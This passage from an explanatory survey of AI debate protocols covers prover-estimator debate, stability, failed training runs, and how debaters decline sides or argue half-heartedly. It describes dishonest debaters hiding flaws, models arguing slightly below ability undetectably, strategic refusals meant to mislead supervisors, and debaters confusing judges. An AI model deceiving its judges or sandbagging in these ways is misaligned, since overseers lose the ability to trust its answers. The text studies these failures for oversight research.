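A debater could also assign each claim a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their prover-estimator debate protocol around this kind of partial concession. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them but never chooses one to attack. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until human judgement settles the last one.

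In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but gives a 0% chance that all ten are true, so he mostly concedes each claim without conceding the argument. Alice cannot find the false claim either, so the one she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01.

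The size of Bob's error determines the reward. In the final round, a human judge scores the claim 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If Alice chose the right direction, she gains the difference between that score and Bob's probability, and Bob loses the same amount. If she chose the wrong direction, she loses that amount and Bob gains it.

Say that both debaters think there is a 90% chance that the human will judge the claim true.

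| Bob's stated probability | Alice's best reply | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Too high | 0.1 |
| 90% | Any | 0 |
| 50% | Too low | 0.4 |

Bob does best by stating exactly what he believes. There is no threshold below which he gives up entirely, and he gains nothing by disputing a claim he thinks is probably true.

The earlier rounds are for checking whether Bob is consistent. He might say a claim has an 80% chance of being true, then give its subclaims probabilities that imply only 30%. If Alice said that 80% was too high, she gains half that round's stake on average. The stakes rise with each round, so once Bob has to be consistent or face human judgement, he loses more than he gained by misleading her earlier. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random according to Bob's first estimate.

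### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results, subject to several conditions. An honest Alice can earn a positive reward against any Bob if she has a suitable way to divide up her answer. If Alice is often dishonest, some Bob with only somewhat more computing power than she has can keep her average reward below what honesty would earn.

Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up in her argument. Each round must also have few subclaims, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false answers, and each additional subclaim doubles the number of combinations.

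Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026 because their original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem.

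Suppose a drug works if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To reverse the majority, 17 of those 66 studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies supported the drug, a single mistake would reverse the majority and ρ would be 50. When a conclusion holds only if ten claims are all true, as in the prime-number example, ρ is 10.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds even when they use unstable arguments, but an honest prover may lose if its only argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to block obfuscated ones. This would be a serious problem in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserve debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

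Stable arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty appears after roughly 4³ = 64 debates. A critic that guesses among ten subclaims in each of three rounds needs about 1,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw.

The guarantee also assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob responds to a fixed strategy of Alice's. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so Alice may still do well with a false answer to a particular one.

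### Objecting to the shape of an argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a choice between two objections. Bob can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

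In one example, Alice supports a claim by saying that most papers in a field agree with it. If she says that 66 out of 99 papers agree, as in the drug example, and the claim is false, at least 17 of her subclaims must be false, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her. If she says that only 50 papers agree, just one of the 50 subclaims may be false. Bob would probably miss it, so he instead objects that her argument is too sensitive, and wins.

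This gives an honest debater a useful reply to some obfuscated arguments, so it does not have to accept an argument just because it cannot find the false step. In the prime-number example, it can point out that the conclusion depends on all ten claims.

Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee so that honesty is each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever its opponent does. They argue that such an equilibrium is much easier to train towards than one in which Bob must adapt to Alice.

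However, their protocol works only for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, so a correct but delicate argument still loses. They prove that no protocol can find flaws with substantially fewer human judgements unless it makes further assumptions about how people judge. They did not train any models.

### Training an estimator

As with the 2018 proposal, training may not find the best strategies, and there has been little theoretical work on whether it does. Lechner and colleagues identify two earlier papers as the closest to their own, and both give learning methods under which the debaters' average play over many debates approaches an equilibrium. But a developer would normally deploy the model from the end of training, which may behave differently from that average.

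Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained both the prover and the estimator in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, the reading test from earlier experiments. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a story was correct. Both roles started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate.

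The researchers updated the estimator on every iteration and the prover on every fifth. They used reinforcement learning only for the prover. They trained the estimator directly on the stronger models' verdicts, penalising it by the square of its error:

(verdict − probability)²,

where the verdict is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always says 50% has a penalty of 0.25, whatever the verdict.

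Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. In the smallest model's run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. The larger models did no better. Their estimates still fluctuated widely, and their prover rewards were close to zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

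A debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator had access to the story, but its estimates stayed near 50% at every level. Such estimates give neither side useful information, because they are about the same for sound and unsound claims.

Guan and Hou describe the failure as a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training. They call it structural rather than a result of small models, but they also list model size and computing power among their limitations. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because a prover that cannot write relevant subclaims would fail under almost any reward.

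The experiment also leaves the value of partial concession largely untested. The protocol penalizes the estimator for errors that the prover exposes, which is meant to make honest probabilities its best strategy. Guan and Hou instead gave the estimator the stronger models' verdicts on its subclaims, so its training did not depend on the prover finding its mistakes. Their debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscated arguments.

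Guan and Hou do not think their results refute the theory. They propose first checking that the judge's verdicts are reliable, then training an estimator to give accurate probabilities on a cleaner set of subclaims. They would test arguments with hidden flaws only once both roles can train together without becoming unstable.

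## Declining a side and admitting ignorance

Besides conceding after it has begun to argue, a debater assigned F in the running example could avoid making a proper case for it in three ways. It could refuse the side before the debate starts, which leaves the judge with no debate. It could claim that nobody can settle the question, which adds a third possible answer that it may then have to defend. Or it could argue for F half-heartedly without saying so, which is harder to notice because the transcript looks like any other debate that the true side won.

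### Debaters that lie badly

In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected people to be reluctant to lie, because people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI systems are not. Developers have since used human feedback to train language models to be honest, and the models now tend to avoid lying too.

Khan and colleagues found this reluctance on tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. A model with the wrong answer often conceded, or pointed out the errors it had put into its own solution to reach that answer. New prompts did not solve the problem. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt once made it concede on an extra 3% of questions, and some changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models.

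They had more success with their choice of questions. A long story contains many quotations that make a tempting wrong answer look right, so a model can defend that answer without inventing a faulty proof. They also gave both debaters the same prompt, because a model is more likely to give up if the prompt reveals that its answer is wrong. They did not try "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but lack the usual training in honesty, though they expected these to make better debaters on the other tests.

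In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues used MMLU as one of nine tasks. They acknowledge that honesty training may have put the dishonest debater at a disadvantage, and they leave testing helpful-only models to future work.

### Counting refusals

The most detailed recent counts of how often models decline come from tests of persuasion. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the models had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, with 120 questions and eleven persuasion strategies for each. Models declined, either openly or by correcting the false claim, in between 12% (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of their paragraphs. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly but corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs,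 so a count of open refusals would have missed nearly all the cases in which it declined.

More capable models declined more often and seemed to lie better when they did lie. GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs supporting the false claim convinced the model reading them 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the fifteen models.

How a model is asked also affects whether it declines. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when a simulated user asked directly for its opinion. When the user argued with a model instead, every model tested engaged in at least 99% of conversations. Llama was also inconsistent, refusing all three types of simulated user on only 3 of 38 topics. The topics were matters of opinion, so these figures do not measure how often a debater would refuse to defend a falsehood.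 They do suggest that a refusal rate from one prompt format may not hold in another.

Half-hearted advocacy is harder to count than refusal. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user of various claims and sorted the replies into persuasion attempts, refusals, and replies that were neither. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o refused in 28% of its first replies. Five evaluator models judged the same conversations, and their estimates of the share of replies that were neither ranged from 7% to 16%.

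Kowal and colleagues also told GPT-4o how hard to try and had an evaluator guess that level of effort from the reply. The evaluator was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% on a 100-point scale. An experimenter could probably detect a debater that makes no case at all, but not one that argues slightly below its ability.

If false answers rarely win, the judge may be good at catching lies or the debaters may be bad at telling them. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model gave up whenever it had to defend the wrong answer, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would be useless on questions where the model did not know the answer. They advise researchers to choose debaters and prompts by their win rate across both sides, not by judge accuracy, which improves when the dishonest debater gives up.

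### What happens to the accuracy figure

Researchers have no standard way to treat refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted tests from seven academic studies, five of which do not mention refusals. Another, *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), reports refusals of unethical tasks as a safety result, then analyses each model's persuasion strategies only on the tasks it accepted, so the strategy results for different models come from different sets of tasks.

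A numerical example shows how much the treatment of declined debates can matter. Suppose an experimenter plans 1,000 debates, each on a different question, and the debater assigned the false answer declines in 40% of them, leaving 600. Suppose also that debaters decline when the falsehood is easy to see through. If they always argued the false answer instead, the judge would be right on 85% of the 400 declined questions and 60% of the other 600, or 70% overall.

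| What happens on the 400 questions | Debates counted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A committed liar defends the false answer | 1,000 | 70% |
| The debater argues weakly, and the judge is right 95% of the time | 1,000 | 74% |
| The debater refuses, and the experimenter counts a win for the truth | 1,000 | 76% |
| The debater refuses, and the experimenter discards the debate | 600 | 60% |

Weak advocacy makes the protocol look 4 points more accurate than it would be against a committed liar. Discarding the declined questions makes it look 10 points less accurate, because the remaining questions are harder than average. Discarding them could also overstate accuracy. If debaters declined the questions on which their lies would have worked best, and the judge would have been right on only 55% of those, accuracy on the remaining 600 would be 80%.

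GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% success rate has the same weakness. The model may have supported false claims mainly where they were plausible, so the figure does not measure how persuasive the paragraphs it declined to write would have been.

Discarding refusals and empty replies can also leave too little data. Another of the nine tests was a debate in which the model defended an assigned wrong answer against two other agents. Dementaviciute and colleagues could score all fifteen models on 185 questions when they counted refusals and empty replies as failures, but on only 77 when they excluded them. A tight length limit, which cut some replies short, may account for part of the loss. The test's reliability score, which measures how closely the models' results on two halves of the questions match, was already below the researchers' target of 0.80, at 0.74. It fell to 0.39 on the 77 questions.

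Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers can avoid these choices by testing a model before its final safety training. Outside researchers usually have access only to the released model.

Reinforcement learning might remove the reluctance. In the 2026 mathematics runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the reward for winning overrode a prompt to give wrong answers, and it might override a habit of honesty too. Practice might also make models better liars, since Carro and colleagues cite research in which practice made lying easier for people. If training has either effect, accuracy figures from reluctant debaters will overestimate accuracy with trained ones.

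### Paying a debater to decline

A designer could instead let a debater decline its side and receive a payoff of r. The debater would then decline when its chance of winning is below (1 + r)/2, the same threshold as for concession, but it would have to estimate that chance before hearing its opponent.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the debater with the true answer has an 85% chance of winning on each of the 400 easier questions and a 60% chance on each of the 600 harder ones. The debater with the false answer then has a 15% chance on each easier question and a 40% chance on each harder one.

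| Pay for declining (r) | Declines if its chance is below | Sides declined on the 400 easier questions | Sides declined on the 600 harder questions | Debates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 10% | none | none | 1,000 |
| −0.5 | 25% | F | none | 600 |
| −0.1 | 45% | F | F | 0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | F | T and F | 0 |

At −0.8, the option is never worth using. At −0.5, it removes the same 400 contests as before, so the judge's accuracy on the rest is again 60%. At −0.1, no debates are left, although the debaters with the true answers are still willing to argue. At 0.3, nobody will argue for either answer to a hard question.

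If r is above zero, two copies of a model also get more by both declining than by arguing, which gets them an average of 0. A useful r therefore has to be below zero, and how far below depends on how lopsided the questions are.

A debater that is rewarded for declining a side will decide based on its chance of winning, not on whether it believes that side is true. If the judge tends to get a question wrong, the debater assigned the true answer will decline. A model trained to be honest may instead decline because it believes its side is false, even when it could have won. An outside observer can't tell these two kinds of refusal apart.

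### What a refusal tells the judge

A judge who learns that a debater has refused a side might conclude that the side is false. The reliability of that inference depends on the debater's knowledge. Suppose a debater believes the right answer to 800 of 1,000 questions and refuses half the sides it believes to be false. It then refuses 400 false sides and 100 true ones, so 80% of the sides it refuses are false.

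A judge who rules against every refused side is right in 400 of those 500 cases, or 80%. This matches the model's accuracy because the judge has only adopted the model's answers. The 100 errors are on questions where the model is wrong and the judge most needed to hear the case for T.

A model's willingness to argue also becomes evidence that its side is true. In consultancy, this model would accept 900 of the 1,000 true sides and 600 of the 1,000 false ones. When the consultant agrees to argue, the judge should therefore start out 60% confident in its answer (900 out of 1,500) instead of 50%. A dishonest model could exploit this by declining obvious falsehoods and arguing for subtler ones. In a debate, both speakers have agreed to take part, so their willingness isn't evidence for either side.

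A model could also refuse a true side to discredit it. In the running example with r at −0.5, refusing T lowers the average reward from 0.4 to −0.5. Training would discourage that, but a model trying to mislead its supervisors on one important question might still refuse.

The experimenter could hide refusals from the judge and give the declined side to another model. A copy of the same model would often refuse for the same reason, so the replacement would need different training.

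### Arguing that a question cannot be settled

Refusing to argue a side matters mainly when the rules assign sides. When debaters choose their own sides, a debater that does not know the answer can say so, and Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward this. Without that reward, questions that are too hard for the debaters or too long to debate might produce wrong answers that nobody could distinguish from right ones.

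A debater who admits ignorance must successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. On the holiday question, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob must name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to weigh.

Their clearest example is a debate of 100 moves about who would win a long board game. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve in 100 moves. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved that the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

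Alice needs more than the existence of long games to claim ignorance successfully. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small games that can last three moves but are debated in only two. In each, one player wants a low final score and the other a high one, and the debate is about whether the first can keep it to 4 or less. In one game, the first player can steer towards a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so a claim of ignorance fails. In the other, the only way to avoid the three-move line is to accept a score of 10, so the claim succeeds. The true score in this game is 5, but a two-move debate cannot establish that.

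In the running example, a claim of ignorance would be a third answer. If it beats T with probability u, it is worth 2u − 1 against an opponent arguing for T. Debaters who would both have chosen T will switch to claiming ignorance once u is above 0.5. If u is above 0.5 on every question, they will always claim ignorance, and Irving and colleagues warn that debate is then useless.

They add that developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance that often. Developers might miss the opposite failure, in which Alice should admit ignorance but answers anyway, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out. Irving and colleagues still consider honest ignorance a much better way to fail than a successful lie, which they say could be disastrous.

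Most later experiments have not allowed such claims. A debater defending one of two fixed answers cannot argue that neither is justified without abandoning its side. In the 2026 mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, a solution with no final answer received a negative reward, while a wrong answer that persuaded nobody received zero, so guessing always scored better than leaving the answer out. That rule makes sense when every problem has a known answer, but on open research questions it would teach a model to guess.

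### A judge who may decline to decide

The judge can be uncertain too. Suppose the judge in the running example is confident in T in 50% of debates, confident in F in 10%, and has no idea in the other 40%. A judge who must decide tosses a coin in the uncertain debates and so picks T in 70% of all debates. If the judge may instead answer "I don't know" and split the reward, each debater gets 0 in the uncertain debates.

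The new option does not change the average rewards. Arguing for T still earns 0.4 on average (0.5 − 0.1). But when the judge gives a verdict, it is right 83% of the time instead of 70%. The rewards are also less noisy. Their average squared distance from 0.4 falls from 0.84 to 0.44, so training needs fewer debates to find the same difference.

This calculation assumes that the judge abstains only when it would otherwise have guessed, but human judges may abstain too readily. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, judges were right in 88% of debates. Dropping every verdict with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The dropped verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, far better than guessing. If the judges had said "I don't know" in all those cases, the average reward for defending the true answer would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.57.

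Those debaters did not know that low-confidence verdicts might not count. A debater that knew this could try to confuse the judge. In the running example, defending F is worth −0.4 and a debate that ends in "I don't know" is worth 0, so the debater assigned F gains by making the question look unanswerable. Under the 2018 rule, a debater has to defend a claim of ignorance against an opponent who can refute it.

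The designer could discourage debaters from confusing the judge by giving both debaters −0.5 when the judge abstains. The debater assigned F would then prefer to argue unless its chance of winning fell below 25%. However, a debater might also keep quiet about a real flaw that is hard to explain, as in Kovařík's example.

Irving and colleagues considered a finer scale, on which the judge gives one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other debater the opposite score. They worried that when only winning counts, a losing debater gambles, as a losing player does in the board game Go.

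Suppose a debater will score −0.2 if it argues carefully. A misleading argument has a 25% chance of raising its score to 0.4 and a 75% chance of lowering it to −0.8, for an average of −0.5. With graded scores, the debater therefore does better by arguing carefully. If the judge only names a winner, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The careful argument then always scores −1 and the misleading one averages −0.5, so the debater misleads.

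Graded scores require more from the judge, which has to say how much better one case was. They also work only if the judge can tell when it is uncertain. If a misleading argument makes the judge confident in the wrong answer, neither a finer scale nor the option to abstain will help.
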